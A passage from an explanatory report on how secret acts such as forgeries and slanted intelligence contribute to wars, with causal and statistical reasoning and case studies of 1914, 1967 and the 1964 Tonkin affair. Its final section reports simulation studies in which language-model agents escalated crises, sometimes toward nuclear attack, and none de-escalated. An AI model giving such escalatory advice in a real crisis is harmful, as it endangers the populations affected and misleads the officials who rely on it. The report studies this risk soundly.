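The formula is exact only under two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that the crises with a push would have been as dangerous without it as the comparison crises were. A forger might well choose crises that already looked likely to lead to war. If the hundred crises would have produced eleven wars without any forgeries, rather than ten, the forgeries made the difference in only one of the twelve wars, or 8 per cent. If the forger preferred quiet crises that would have produced only five wars, the forgeries made the difference in seven, or 58 per cent.

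The other assumption is that the push never prevents a war. This could easily be false, since an alarming report might frighten one cabinet into attacking and another into negotiating. In the most extreme case, the forgeries prevent all ten wars that would otherwise have happened and cause twelve others. The total still rises from ten to twelve, but all twelve wars depended on a forgery. So if a push can also prevent war, the figure could be anywhere from 17 to 100 per cent.

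The 10 and 12 per cent figures are also hard to obtain. An epidemiologist could estimate such figures by following many patients. A researcher studying war would need roughly 3,000 comparable crises with a push and 3,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 12 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. No archive contains nearly that many, so the figures for a single crisis have to come from informed judgement.

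After an event, people tend to think it was more likely than it seemed at the time. Lebow describes this hindsight bias as one reason scholars see so many wars as overdetermined. He also found it when he and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped end the Cold War. Almost all of them thought it had to end when and how it did, yet they insisted that the developments they had worked on themselves could easily have turned out differently. They seemed unaware of the contradiction and struggled to resolve it when pressed.

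This kind of hindsight would help a forger. If a historian remembers Norland's crisis as having had a 30 per cent chance of ending in war without the forgery, and still thinks the forgery added two percentage points, the probability of necessity falls from 17 per cent to 6 per cent.

So far the calculation has assumed that the report was a forgery. If an investigator is unsure of that, the answer has to be lower. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), the investigator should then multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the act took place, given the outcome. If Norland's commission thinks it 60 per cent likely that the report was a forgery, the 17 per cent falls to about 10 per cent.

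### Evidence about the channel

The 17 per cent figure is an average over all wars that follow a push, but an investigator usually has more evidence about a particular war. Tian and Pearl show how much extra evidence can matter with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr A, who had taken a drug. In the manufacturer's experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not given it. The simple formula gives a probability of necessity of 12.5 per cent, so the manufacturer seems safe from liability.

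But Mr A chose to take the drug, and the plaintiff has data on patients who made their own choice. Of those who took it, 2 in every 1,000 died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who did not. Equal numbers of patients made each choice, so the deaths among those who avoided the drug amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is exactly the number who would have died if nobody had taken it. Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore among those who avoided it. Mr A took it, so the probability that it killed him is 100 per cent. The logic is sound, though Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers.

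Evidence about a crisis can work in a similar way. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring other features of the cases can narrow the possible range of such a probability. For a forged report, the most useful features concern the channel through which it was supposed to act, including the courier, the analyst who vouched for it and the ministers who read it.

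Suppose that full minutes survive from all twelve wars in the example. In the two wars that depended on the forged report, a minister cites it while changing sides to vote for war. In the other ten, the cabinet had enough other reasons for war, but in one of them a minister also cites the report while changing sides. If an investigator finds such a passage in the minutes of a particular war, that war must be one of these three. The forgery made the difference in two of them, so the probability of necessity rises from 17 per cent to 67 per cent.

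A citation is weaker evidence if ministers tend to cite whatever justification is available. If they cite the report in five of the ten wars that would have happened anyway, finding a citation raises the figure only to two in seven, or 29 per cent. The figure exceeds one half only if citations are more than five times as common in wars that depended on the report as in wars that did not. A diary entry from the day before, in which the same minister still opposed war, would be better evidence than a speech to parliament afterwards.

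Examining the channel can also show that a push had no effect. If the analyst threw the report away unread, it made no difference, whatever the average effect of such reports. Tian and Pearl themselves call the probability of necessity too crude for causes that work through several stages, because the analysis then has to include the steps in between. They also warn that such calculations assume constant background conditions, which is reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for an economy subject to sudden shocks. The same doubt applies to a crisis in which governments keep reacting to one another.

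### Degrees of responsibility

Even complete minutes would not solve the problem of the two fires. If the commission knew for certain that the cabinet would have voted for war without the forgery, the probability of necessity would be zero, even though the forgery had changed several votes. For cases like this, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on the act.

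Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins by six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result alone. No other vote has to switch first, so N is zero and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins by eleven to nothing, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is five and each voter's degree is 1/6. They remark that in ordinary language the cause of such a victory is somewhat "diffuse".

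Suppose that Norland's cabinet also has eleven members and that the forged report persuaded two of them to vote for war. If the vote was seven to four, the war depended on the report, so the report's degree of responsibility is 1. If the vote was nine to two, the cabinet would still have voted for war without the report, by seven to four. The report would have made the difference only if two more ministers had opposed the war, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3.

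These degrees are not shares of a whole, because they need not add up to 1. In the six-to-five election, each of the six voters on the winning side has a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It also shows that the degree depends on which changes an investigator is willing to imagine. For example, one voter might control a block of eight votes and another a block of three, with both supporting the winner. If the larger block could have split four to four, the smaller one would have been decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If blocks can never split, the smaller one could not have mattered and its degree is zero. Norland's commission would have the same difficulty if two of the ministers always voted as the prime minister told them.

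Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears full responsibility for the death and the others bear none, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A forger who expects to make the difference in two crises out of a hundred has a degree of blame of at least 2 per cent, whether or not war follows. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this measure leaves out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, so it is not a complete moral judgement.

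### Would many pushes show in the statistics of war?

If a government pushed in one crisis after another, wars might become more frequent, and the pushes might then be detectable statistically even if no forgery were ever discovered. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a simple model in which wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Their sizes follow a power law, so most wars are fairly small and a very few are enormous.

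In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested Richardson's model on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The model fitted the timing of the wars and the sizes of those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths.

Clauset then asked whether the relative peace since the Second World War is a real change. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. They began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, and only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, about 62 per cent contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about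 another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years.

Other researchers do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Spagat and Pinker criticised Clauset's conclusion because he had not directly compared the periods immediately before and after the Second World War. It also reports that Hjort found 1965 to be the most likely date for a change in the sizes of wars. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård later put the date at 1950, according to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026). Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in raw battle deaths, but a likely decline from 1947 onwards in battle deaths divided by world population. Clauset objects to dividing by world population because it implies that a larger population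 in Canada should make a war in Yemen deadlier.

Experts can therefore look at the same two centuries of data and disagree about whether the risk of large wars has fallen. Clauset rules out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. In the original 2018 paper, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes, he suggests that individuals help shape particular wars but that the international system moderates their effect over longer periods.

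Covert pushes would be still harder to detect. Suppose that a war begins every two years on average, close to Clauset's figure, and that someone starts to push in every crisis, raising the chance of war from 10 per cent to 12 per cent each time. Wars would then become a fifth more frequent. A statistician who knew the old rate exactly, accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wanted an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise would need about 340 years of data. At the old rate, the expected total over that time is 170 wars, with a standard deviation of about 13, so only a total above about 190 would be convincing. With the pushes, the expected total is 204, so they would have caused about 34 extra wars by the time the statistician had a good chance of noticing them.

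In practice nobody knows the old rate exactly. If the statistician had to estimate it from the 95 wars in Clauset's data, even endless observation of the new rate would give only a little better than an even chance of detecting the rise, because the uncertainty about the old rate would remain. Pushes in only one crisis out of ten would raise the frequency of war by 2 per cent, and detecting that would take about 31,000 years even if the old rate were known. A campaign that doubled the frequency of war could be detected in about twenty years.

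The waiting times are this long because the calculations use only the dates of wars. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten his own estimate somewhat. For covert pushes, the most useful information would be a list of the crises in which somebody had pushed, which statisticians could get only from people who had investigated each crisis.

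## How have secret contributions to past wars come to light?

Any list of secret contributions to wars has to start from crises that someone has already investigated. Three well-documented contributions preceded large wars: the arming of the Sarajevo assassins in 1914, a false Soviet report to Egypt in May 1967, and the slanted intelligence that American leaders received about a supposed naval attack in August 1964. In each case, investigators eventually learned roughly who had done what. They had far more trouble determining what those people intended and how much their actions contributed to the war. Some of the findings took about forty years.

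### The arming of the Sarajevo assassins

Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, was the intelligence chief behind the Sarajevo plot. In 1911 he and other officers had founded a secret society called Unification or Death, or the Black Hand, which wanted Serbia to absorb the neighbouring lands that the society regarded as Serbian. In 1914-1918-online's *Black Hand* (2016), the historian John Paul Newman describes how leading members met young Bosnian nationalists in Belgrade and arranged for a group of them to receive arms and cross into Bosnia to kill the archduke.

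Vienna could prove very little of this in July 1914. Apis himself gave a much fuller account in 1917, when he and other officers were on trial for allegedly plotting to murder the prince regent, Alexander. Serbia was then under occupation, and its army was fighting from Salonica in Greece. Alexander and the government of the prime minister, Nikola Pašić, had made the accusation. Apis and his allies had quarrelled with Pašić over whether soldiers or civilians should govern the territory Serbia had won in the Balkan Wars. Newman calls the charge false and the trial rigged. A firing squad shot Apis and two others that year.

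In a statement to the court, Apis took responsibility for the assassination in Sarajevo. According to a translation that the commentator Orton compiled from two histories, Apis wrote that he hired an agent, Rade Malobabić, to organise it and made small payments to Malobabić's chief accomplices. He believed that Austria-Hungary was planning a war against Serbia and that the archduke led the military party in Vienna. He thought that killing the archduke would avert the war or at least postpone it.

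If Apis was trying to avert a war, he misjudged Franz Ferdinand, who had argued in Vienna against risking war with Russia, and the assassination triggered the war Apis wanted to prevent. But he wrote his confession while on trial for his life, and he had good reason to present himself as protecting his country. The confession is strong evidence that he was involved, since inventing it could hardly have helped him, but much weaker evidence of his motive.

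In the statement, Apis also wrote that he had set up Malobabić's spy network in agreement with Viktor Artamonov, the Russian military attaché, and had paid his agents with money from Artamonov, so the Russians held some of the receipts. He said he decided on the murder only after Artamonov assured him that Russia would not abandon Serbia if Austria-Hungary attacked, but he insisted that he never told Artamonov about the plot. If all of this is true, Artamonov's money and assurance helped bring about the assassination without his knowing it. If Apis was shielding him, Artamonov may have known much more. We can't tell which from the statement, because it rests on Apis's word alone.

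The Serbian government's role is also uncertain. Newman concludes that the evidence does not seriously implicate the government or the crown, although they may have known something beforehand. He names the Black Hand as the mastermind, but Bataković (2013), in *Storm over Serbia*, describes it as defunct since 1913. Prominent members refused to support a military putsch in Serbian Macedonia in May 1914, which Bataković takes as a sign that Apis and a few others were isolated. On that view, one powerful official and his associates were responsible for the plot, rather than the Serbian state that Vienna went to war to punish.

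Apis's statement stayed secret until 1953, when Yugoslavia's communist government published it. That government also reopened the Salonica case and overturned the verdict. It had political reasons to do so, because it admired Apis as an enemy of the old monarchy. Historians disagree about why the first trial took place. Orton thinks it was partly an attempt to come to terms with Austria-Hungary, whose new emperor had offered to restore the exiled Serbian government if it could guarantee an end to subversion. Newman treats this as rumour and sees the trial as the end of a long struggle between soldiers and civilians. The disagreement matters because a government that wanted to give its enemy a culprit for Sarajevo would have welcomed a confession. Newman thinks historians will probably never uncover the full details.

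### The report of eleven brigades

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing about eleven brigades to attack Syria. According to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, the message arrived through at least three channels. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow, and Egypt's intelligence service and foreign ministry each received it in Cairo. The report was false, but Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, and President Nasser began moving troops into Sinai on 14 May. He then had the United Nations (UN) peacekeepers there removed, and on 22 May he announced that he had closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days.

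The Soviet government did not hide from Egypt that it had sent the report, only that the report was untrue. Israeli leaders could tell immediately that it was false, because they knew where their own troops were. In *The Six Day War*, Siman-Tov and Even quote Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, who saw that Syria had passed the story to Egypt and "did not get excited", because similar reports had circulated before. Siman-Tov and Even count this as a mistake. Yariv's officers knew that no attack was coming, and they judged the Egyptians' likely reaction as if the Egyptians knew it too. They recognized the falsehood early enough for that knowledge to be useful, but did not see how to use it.

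The Soviet role became public within weeks because Nasser named the Soviet Union as his source in speeches on 9 June and 23 July, after Egypt's defeat had given him a reason to share the blame. American intelligence had better evidence. The CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), a secret study that the agency released in 2007, refers to an intercepted Egyptian message sent from Moscow to Cairo on 13 May. The message confirmed Nasser's account and identified the official who had briefed the Egyptians as Vladimir Semyonov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister.

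The analysts still could not tell where the rumour had begun. They thought Israel itself might have started it, hoping that a worried Moscow would restrain Syria, whose government was backing guerrilla raids across the border. Investigators may therefore be certain who passed on a false story without knowing who invented it.

Scholars disagree most about what Moscow wanted. In *Foxbats over Dimona*, as Elbahtimy summarises it, Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union manipulated events behind the scenes to bring about a war. *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*, edited by Ro'i and Morozov, replies directly to that book. It argues from newly available archives that Moscow had no intention of starting a war and cared more about its own standing as a Cold War power than about any particular result for Syria or Egypt.

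Elbahtimy reaches a similar view from the Egyptian side, using minutes, testimonies and an interview with Shams Badran, the minister who led a delegation to Moscow from 25 to 28 May. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Badran that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and that "what you achieved is enough". Soviet officials were slow to grant the Egyptians' requests for arms, and even the deliveries they agreed to speed up were not due until July and August. Semyonov privately begged one of the diplomats not to let Egypt start a war.

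These conversations took place almost two weeks after the false report, when Nasser had already closed the gulf. They show that by late May Moscow wanted to avoid a war, but it could have provoked the crisis and then become afraid. The intercepted message is better evidence about 13 May, because in it the Soviets told Egypt to be prepared, to stay calm and not to let Israel draw it into fighting. The precedent of October 1966 is also better evidence. That month the Soviet Union accused Israel of massing troops against Syria, a UN investigation failed to support the charge, and Moscow urged its allies to stay calm, as it did in 1967. Egypt and Syria signed their defence pact about three weeks later.

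The CIA study drew on that precedent. Its analysts thought that the Soviets probably either did not believe the report or had made it up. The Soviets may have wanted Egypt to commit itself openly to Syria to deter further Israeli raids, or they may have wanted to frighten Syria into being more cautious. Yariv also thought that Moscow had meant to save the government in Damascus and then lost control. On the evidence so far, this explanation is more convincing than a plan for war, although it would still mean that Moscow knowingly took a large risk with other countries' armies.

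Accounts differ less on how much the report contributed to the war than on what the Soviets intended by it. The CIA's analysts wrote that it triggered Nasser's mobilisation and so "played a major role" in what he did. Siman-Tov and Even call the Soviet deception a major step towards war, and Elbahtimy says more cautiously that it may have played a key role in the events that led Nasser to close the gulf. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, told a parliamentary committee days after the war that he did not know whether the Egyptians had believed the report. Nasser may also have had his own reasons for mobilising, in which case the report gave him a justification.

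The very similar false alarm of October 1966 had led to a treaty rather than a mobilisation. By May 1967, Israeli pilots had shot down six Syrian aircraft in a single day, two of them over Damascus, and Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had publicly warned Syria of severe consequences. The CIA's analysts thought both events might have made Nasser readier to believe the report. In Mackie's terms, the report looks like a necessary part of a set of conditions that was complete in May but not in October. That would explain why Nasser sent troops into Sinai, but it explains the war less well, because his decision to close the gulf came nine days later and apparently surprised the Soviets.

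### The attack that never happened

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS *Maddox*, an American destroyer gathering intelligence along the coast. South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding nearby islands under an American plan. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress, with only two senators voting against, passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him wide authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

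The second attack never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, had access to the agency's signals intelligence from those days. The NSA's official version had rested on fifteen published reports, but he found 122 relevant ones. Hanyok writes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the North Vietnamese navy spent that night salvaging two of the boats damaged on 2 August and did not know for certain where the destroyers were.

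The affair began with honest mistakes. A Marine listening post in South Vietnam misread a message about the boats as preparation for an attack and warned the destroyers, whose crews then expected one. About three hours later, almost exactly as the ships opened fire, the same post reported that the boats were waiting for a tow. James Stockdale, a navy pilot overhead, saw no boats, and the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, soon radioed his doubts.

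About two hours after news of those doubts reached Washington, the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. The translation became the administration's main proof of the attack, but the NSA's analysts had combined two separate messages. A field station had reported the loss of "two comrades", which became two boats in the NSA's version. One linguist later recalled that the analysts had been unsure whether the intercept concerned 2 August or 4 August. They chose the later date because the message was intercepted at the time of the supposed attack. Hanyok compares this decision to a coin toss.

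Hanyok judged that the distortion that followed was deliberate. From late on 4 August the agency issued summaries that took fragments of genuine intercepts out of context and left out whatever contradicted the claim of an attack. In one summary, the agency wrote that a North Vietnamese officer "had met the enemy", but the original message was about what a boat should do if it met the enemy later. In October Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang compiled a chronology that used six of the 59 relevant reports. Leaving material out made forgery unnecessary, as it had for the editors of the diplomatic collections of the 1920s.

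People publicly doubted the attack long before the evidence was released. The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the official account within weeks. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in 1968, but the NSA gave it only the contents of the chronology, and gave a second Senate committee the same selection in 1975. In 1972 the agency's deputy director, Louis Tordella, conceded to a Senate official that the crucial intercept could refer to the battle of 2 August. In a 1996 book based partly on heavily censored reports, the historian Edwin Moïse pointed out that two supposedly different messages resembled each other.

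Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes how it became public in *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). The researcher Matthew Aid requested the study in April 2004 and went to the *New York Times* when he learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. The agency gave way on 30 November 2005, when it released the first instalment of its *Gulf of Tonkin* collection. People could have had good reasons to doubt in 1964 that the attack had happened, but they had to wait 41 years to learn how the agency had handled the evidence.

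Hanyok attributed the slanting to a small group at the NSA, whose members he mostly did not name. He found no order for it and no note explaining it. Some of the people involved insisted that nobody in the administration had pressed them, and he believed them. He thought they had probably convinced themselves that the attack was real and explained away whatever did not fit. If so, they acted deliberately but did not mean to deceive anyone about whether the attack happened.

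In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's director of policy, Louis Giles, accepted that no attack had taken place but denied that anyone had skewed or withheld the intelligence. He wrote that the chronology was for internal use and had gone to very few people, and that the uncertainty over "comrades" and "boats" had reached President Johnson. The original Vietnamese text was missing, but Giles said the agency routinely destroyed raw intercepts for lack of storage.

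Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing papers were numbered reports and attachments, not raw intercepts. The agency had kept papers of this kind for other messages in the same affair, and no other numbered reports were missing. In December 1967 the director of another intelligence agency had written that the original traffic was still in storage. Hanyok has the stronger argument about the missing papers, but he could not show who removed them, or that anyone did. Two officials of the same agency, with far better access than most investigators have, agreed on the facts of a single night but disagreed about intent.

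How much a contribution mattered depends on which outcome is being explained. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the air strikes happening without the signals intelligence, because the other evidence was so confused. Giles quotes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts and that they were "not the deciding factor", though he had an interest in saying so.

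A later incident supports Hanyok on this point. On 18 September 1964, two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Signals intelligence contained no sign of an attack, searchers found no wreckage, and Johnson ordered no strike even though the military had begun planning one. The comparison is imperfect because Johnson already had his resolution by September, but it suggests that the false translation mattered in August.

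The deliberate slanting probably mattered less to the strikes than the honest errors, because most of it came afterwards. It mainly hid the mistake from the Senate's investigators. In June 1964, an assistant secretary of state had drafted a resolution like the one Congress later passed, and Johnson had set it aside until after the election or a better opportunity. *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later* (Prados 2004) presents White House recordings as evidence that the administration was ready to escalate even on suspect intelligence. The sustained bombing of North Vietnam began only after the attack at Pleiku, and a different pretext might well have served. Hanyok points out, though, that the administration would then have had a real incident to defend, and the exposure of a false one in 1968 damaged trust in the government.

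### The findings side by side

The table gives each finding with the date at which it became reasonably firm, where it did.

| Finding | Arming of the assassins, 1914 | Soviet report, May 1967 | Signals intelligence, August 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Vienna suspected Serbian help in July 1914; Apis confessed in 1917, in a statement published in 1953 | Israel knew at once that the report was false | Doubts about the attack within hours; evidence of selective reporting in 2001, public in 2005 |
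| Attribution | Firm for Apis; open for the Serbian government and Artamonov | Firm for the sender from mid-1967; unknown for the inventor | Firm for NSA staff as a group; mostly unknown for individuals |
| Intent | Known mainly from Apis's own statement | Disputed, with most evidence against a plan for war | Disputed within the NSA |
| Causal weight | Disputed, because nobody knows whether another trigger would have come | Large for Egypt's mobilisation, less clear for the war | Probably large for the air strikes, doubtful for the wider war |

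In all three cases, investigators identified who was responsible even though it was uncertain how much the secret act contributed to the war. They identified Apis from a confession, the Soviet government from a president's speeches, and the NSA from an agency's files, and did not need to explain why the wars broke out.

Disclosure in these cases depended heavily on luck and on quarrels between the people involved. Apis might never have written his statement if he had stayed on good terms with Pašić. Nasser might have protected his ally if Egypt had won. Hanyok's study might have remained classified if the officials who opposed its release had attracted less attention. Three cases cannot show how often such accidents happen, so estimating how many contributions stay hidden requires broader evidence.

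### Open secrets

Governments that plan covert operations have long expected some of them to come out. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* reproduces the definition in NSC 10/2, the 1948 directive behind plausible deniability. It required that unauthorised people should not be able to see that the government was responsible, and that the government could believably deny responsibility if an operation was exposed. A believable denial would have been unnecessary if secrecy could be relied on. The directive covered propaganda, sabotage, economic warfare and help for resistance movements, among other things, but not fighting by regular armed forces. The order it replaced, issued six months earlier, had covered only psychological warfare.

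Cormac and Aldrich argue that deniability of this kind hardly existed even during the Cold War. They call many operations "implausibly deniable", including the large paramilitary campaigns in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan. Files from the former Soviet bloc have also revealed that Soviet intelligence knew about many operations that Western governments believed they were keeping secret from Moscow. Whistleblowers and changes in the news media have made secrets harder to keep since the Cold War.

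Exposure can sometimes serve the sponsor's aims. An operation meant to coerce another government may work only if that government guesses who is behind it. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said of Indonesia's president in the 1950s that it was time to hold "Sukarno's feet to the fire", which would have made little sense if Sukarno had felt no pressure from Washington. Exposure also does not always hurt a leader at home. President Kennedy was astonished to find his approval rating at 82 per cent after the failure at the Bay of Pigs.

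These arguments apply least well to small covert contributions to starting a war. A guerrilla army needs weapons, bases and thousands of recruits, all of which neighbours can see, while a forged document may involve only half a dozen people. A government trying to intimidate a rival may want the rival to guess who is responsible, but one that plants a forgery during a crisis between two other countries gains nothing from being recognised. Cormac and Aldrich themselves say that deniability has been weakest for paramilitary operations.

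The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke has collected the most systematic evidence. For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), O'Rourke searched archives to compile a dataset of all American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. The University of Notre Dame's *Virtual Spheres of Influence and Great Power Politics* (2020) reports at least 64 covert attempts. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes the main findings that covert interventions failed more than 60 per cent of the time and that most did not stay covert.

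These figures give a government reason to doubt that it could keep such an operation secret. But they cover coups, assassinations and support for dissidents, and they come from one unusually open country whose laws and archives give researchers plenty of evidence. A more secretive state might hide its operations better, at least until it collapsed or lost a war.

### The operations nobody has found

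Every sample of covert operations leaves out those that nobody has discovered. A list compiled only from newspaper exposures would have an exposure rate of 100 per cent, however many operations had stayed secret. O'Rourke's dataset is much better, because archives can reveal operations that escaped notice at the time, but it still cannot include those that left no record or whose records remain closed.

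O'Rourke reports that most operations did not stay covert, but counting the operations that researchers never found could lower that share considerably. Suppose that "most" means 40 of the 64 known operations, or 63 per cent. If just 16 more had stayed secret and left nothing for researchers to find, the true share would be 50 per cent, and "most" would no longer be correct. With 200 missing operations, it would be 15 per cent.

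Statisticians sometimes estimate such a gap by comparing two separately compiled lists. Suppose that journalists exposed 40 operations at the time and archives later revealed 44, with 20 appearing on both lists, for a total of 64 known operations. The archives contained half of the operations that the journalists had found. If they also contained half of all operations, then there were 88 in total. In that case, 24 operations are on neither list, and journalists exposed 45 per cent of the total at the time.

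The overlap between the operations journalists found and those that appear in archives can be used to estimate how many are still missing, but only if an operation's chance of appearing in the archives doesn't depend on whether journalists had found it. In practice, scandals prompt inquiries that produce documents, so the two lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also excludes operations that neither journalists nor archives could ever have revealed, such as a plot agreed in conversation between people who are all dead.

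American records give some idea of how many smaller operations there were besides the famous ones. According to the State Department, senior officials approved 163 covert actions under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. But a Senate committee estimated in 1976 that such officials had individually considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961. The rest were cheap and low in risk. From 1963 the agency used a threshold of $25,000, along with tests of risk and political sensitivity, to decide which projects to submit to these officials. Forging a letter could cost less than that, but the agency should still have submitted any attempt to start a war because of its risk and political sensitivity.

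The Senate committee could count thousands of minor projects because an agency that spends public money keeps files, even on work it never expects to discuss. An official acting without his government's approval, as Apis did, may leave far fewer records, although even Apis asked for receipts.

Investigators can also believe they have found operations that never took place. After Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the morning of 5 June 1967, Egypt accused the United States and Britain of taking part. Nasser wrote to his allies two days later that his high command had confirmed American and British collusion "beyond any doubt". American aircraft had not taken part, and the CIA study suggests that the Egyptians had misread the origin of Israeli planes flying in low over the Mediterranean. A mistake like this can produce a false accusation without anyone planting evidence. A list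 of exposed contributions may therefore include some that never happened, as well as omitting real ones.

The sample also over-represents pushes that seem to have worked. Historians study the weeks before a war much more closely than the weeks before a crisis that ended peacefully, so they are more likely to find a forged report if fighting followed it. All three cases above come from the approach to a major war. Such cases make small pushes look more powerful than they are. O'Rourke, who chose operations by their aim and not by their result, found that more than 60 per cent of them failed.

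## What could an AI system add to a crisis already under way?

In August 1964, American intelligence officers translated intercepted messages, decided which ones mattered and summarised them for the president. Their mistakes helped bring about air strikes on North Vietnam. AI systems can now do all of this work, so they could make similar mistakes in a future crisis, with or without anyone tampering with them. Experiments since 2024 have found that small changes to a language model's input can noticeably change how aggressive its advice is. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether such advice influences real governments.

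### Where AI output reaches a decision

An AI system could affect a crisis most directly through advice and summaries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes tools being developed to help senior officials plan for possible crises and compare courses of action. In its example, a staff officer at the U.S. European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest ways to deter Russia. The officer might then pass the best suggestions to the commander, who would never see the model's answer itself.

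Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), but AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should become part of nuclear command and control. The experts Hirsh consulted worried most that decisions about nuclear weapons were becoming harder to separate from decisions about conventional ones.

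An AI system could also contribute to a crisis through its use in warning and surveillance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) considers a military using machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, to detect missile launches. There are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the program on simulated ones, and it could fail unpredictably in situations the simulations left out. An adversary or a third party might also hack it or feed it false signals.

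AI surveillance could make a crisis more dangerous even if it worked perfectly. A government that believed its rival could track its submarines and mobile missile launchers might feel pressure to fire first, before losing them. Horowitz doubts that tracking will soon become that good. An attacker would have to follow many launchers at once and get their positions to its weapons before the launchers moved again.

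Fakes can reach officials through the news as well as through intelligence channels. In May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, an altered video spread online in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. That doesn't show that the video affected any decision, and neither government has published the minutes that might show whether it did. A direct effect seems unlikely, because Pakistan's commanders knew what their spokesman had said, and India's had their own information about the air battle. But the video might have had an indirect effect if it persuaded some of the Indian public that the fighting was going well, which could have made it slightly harder for Indian leaders to stop.

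AI could also shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide, depending on where a military uses it. If it speeds up conventional warfare, Horowitz writes, governments may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by preparing to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or by authorizing field commanders in advance to launch. But a program that spotted a missile sooner would give leaders more time to check whether the warning was real.

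### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave an early warning about AI advice, based on an experiment that Elbaum and Panter describe and partly repeat. Eight AI agents, each playing a country with its own history and aims, interacted for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every agent chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Scores for these actions ranged from −2, for steps such as disarmament, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

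Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and none calmed the crisis over the fourteen days. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was also the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. That suggests that ordinary safety training reduces the tendency to escalate but doesn't remove it.

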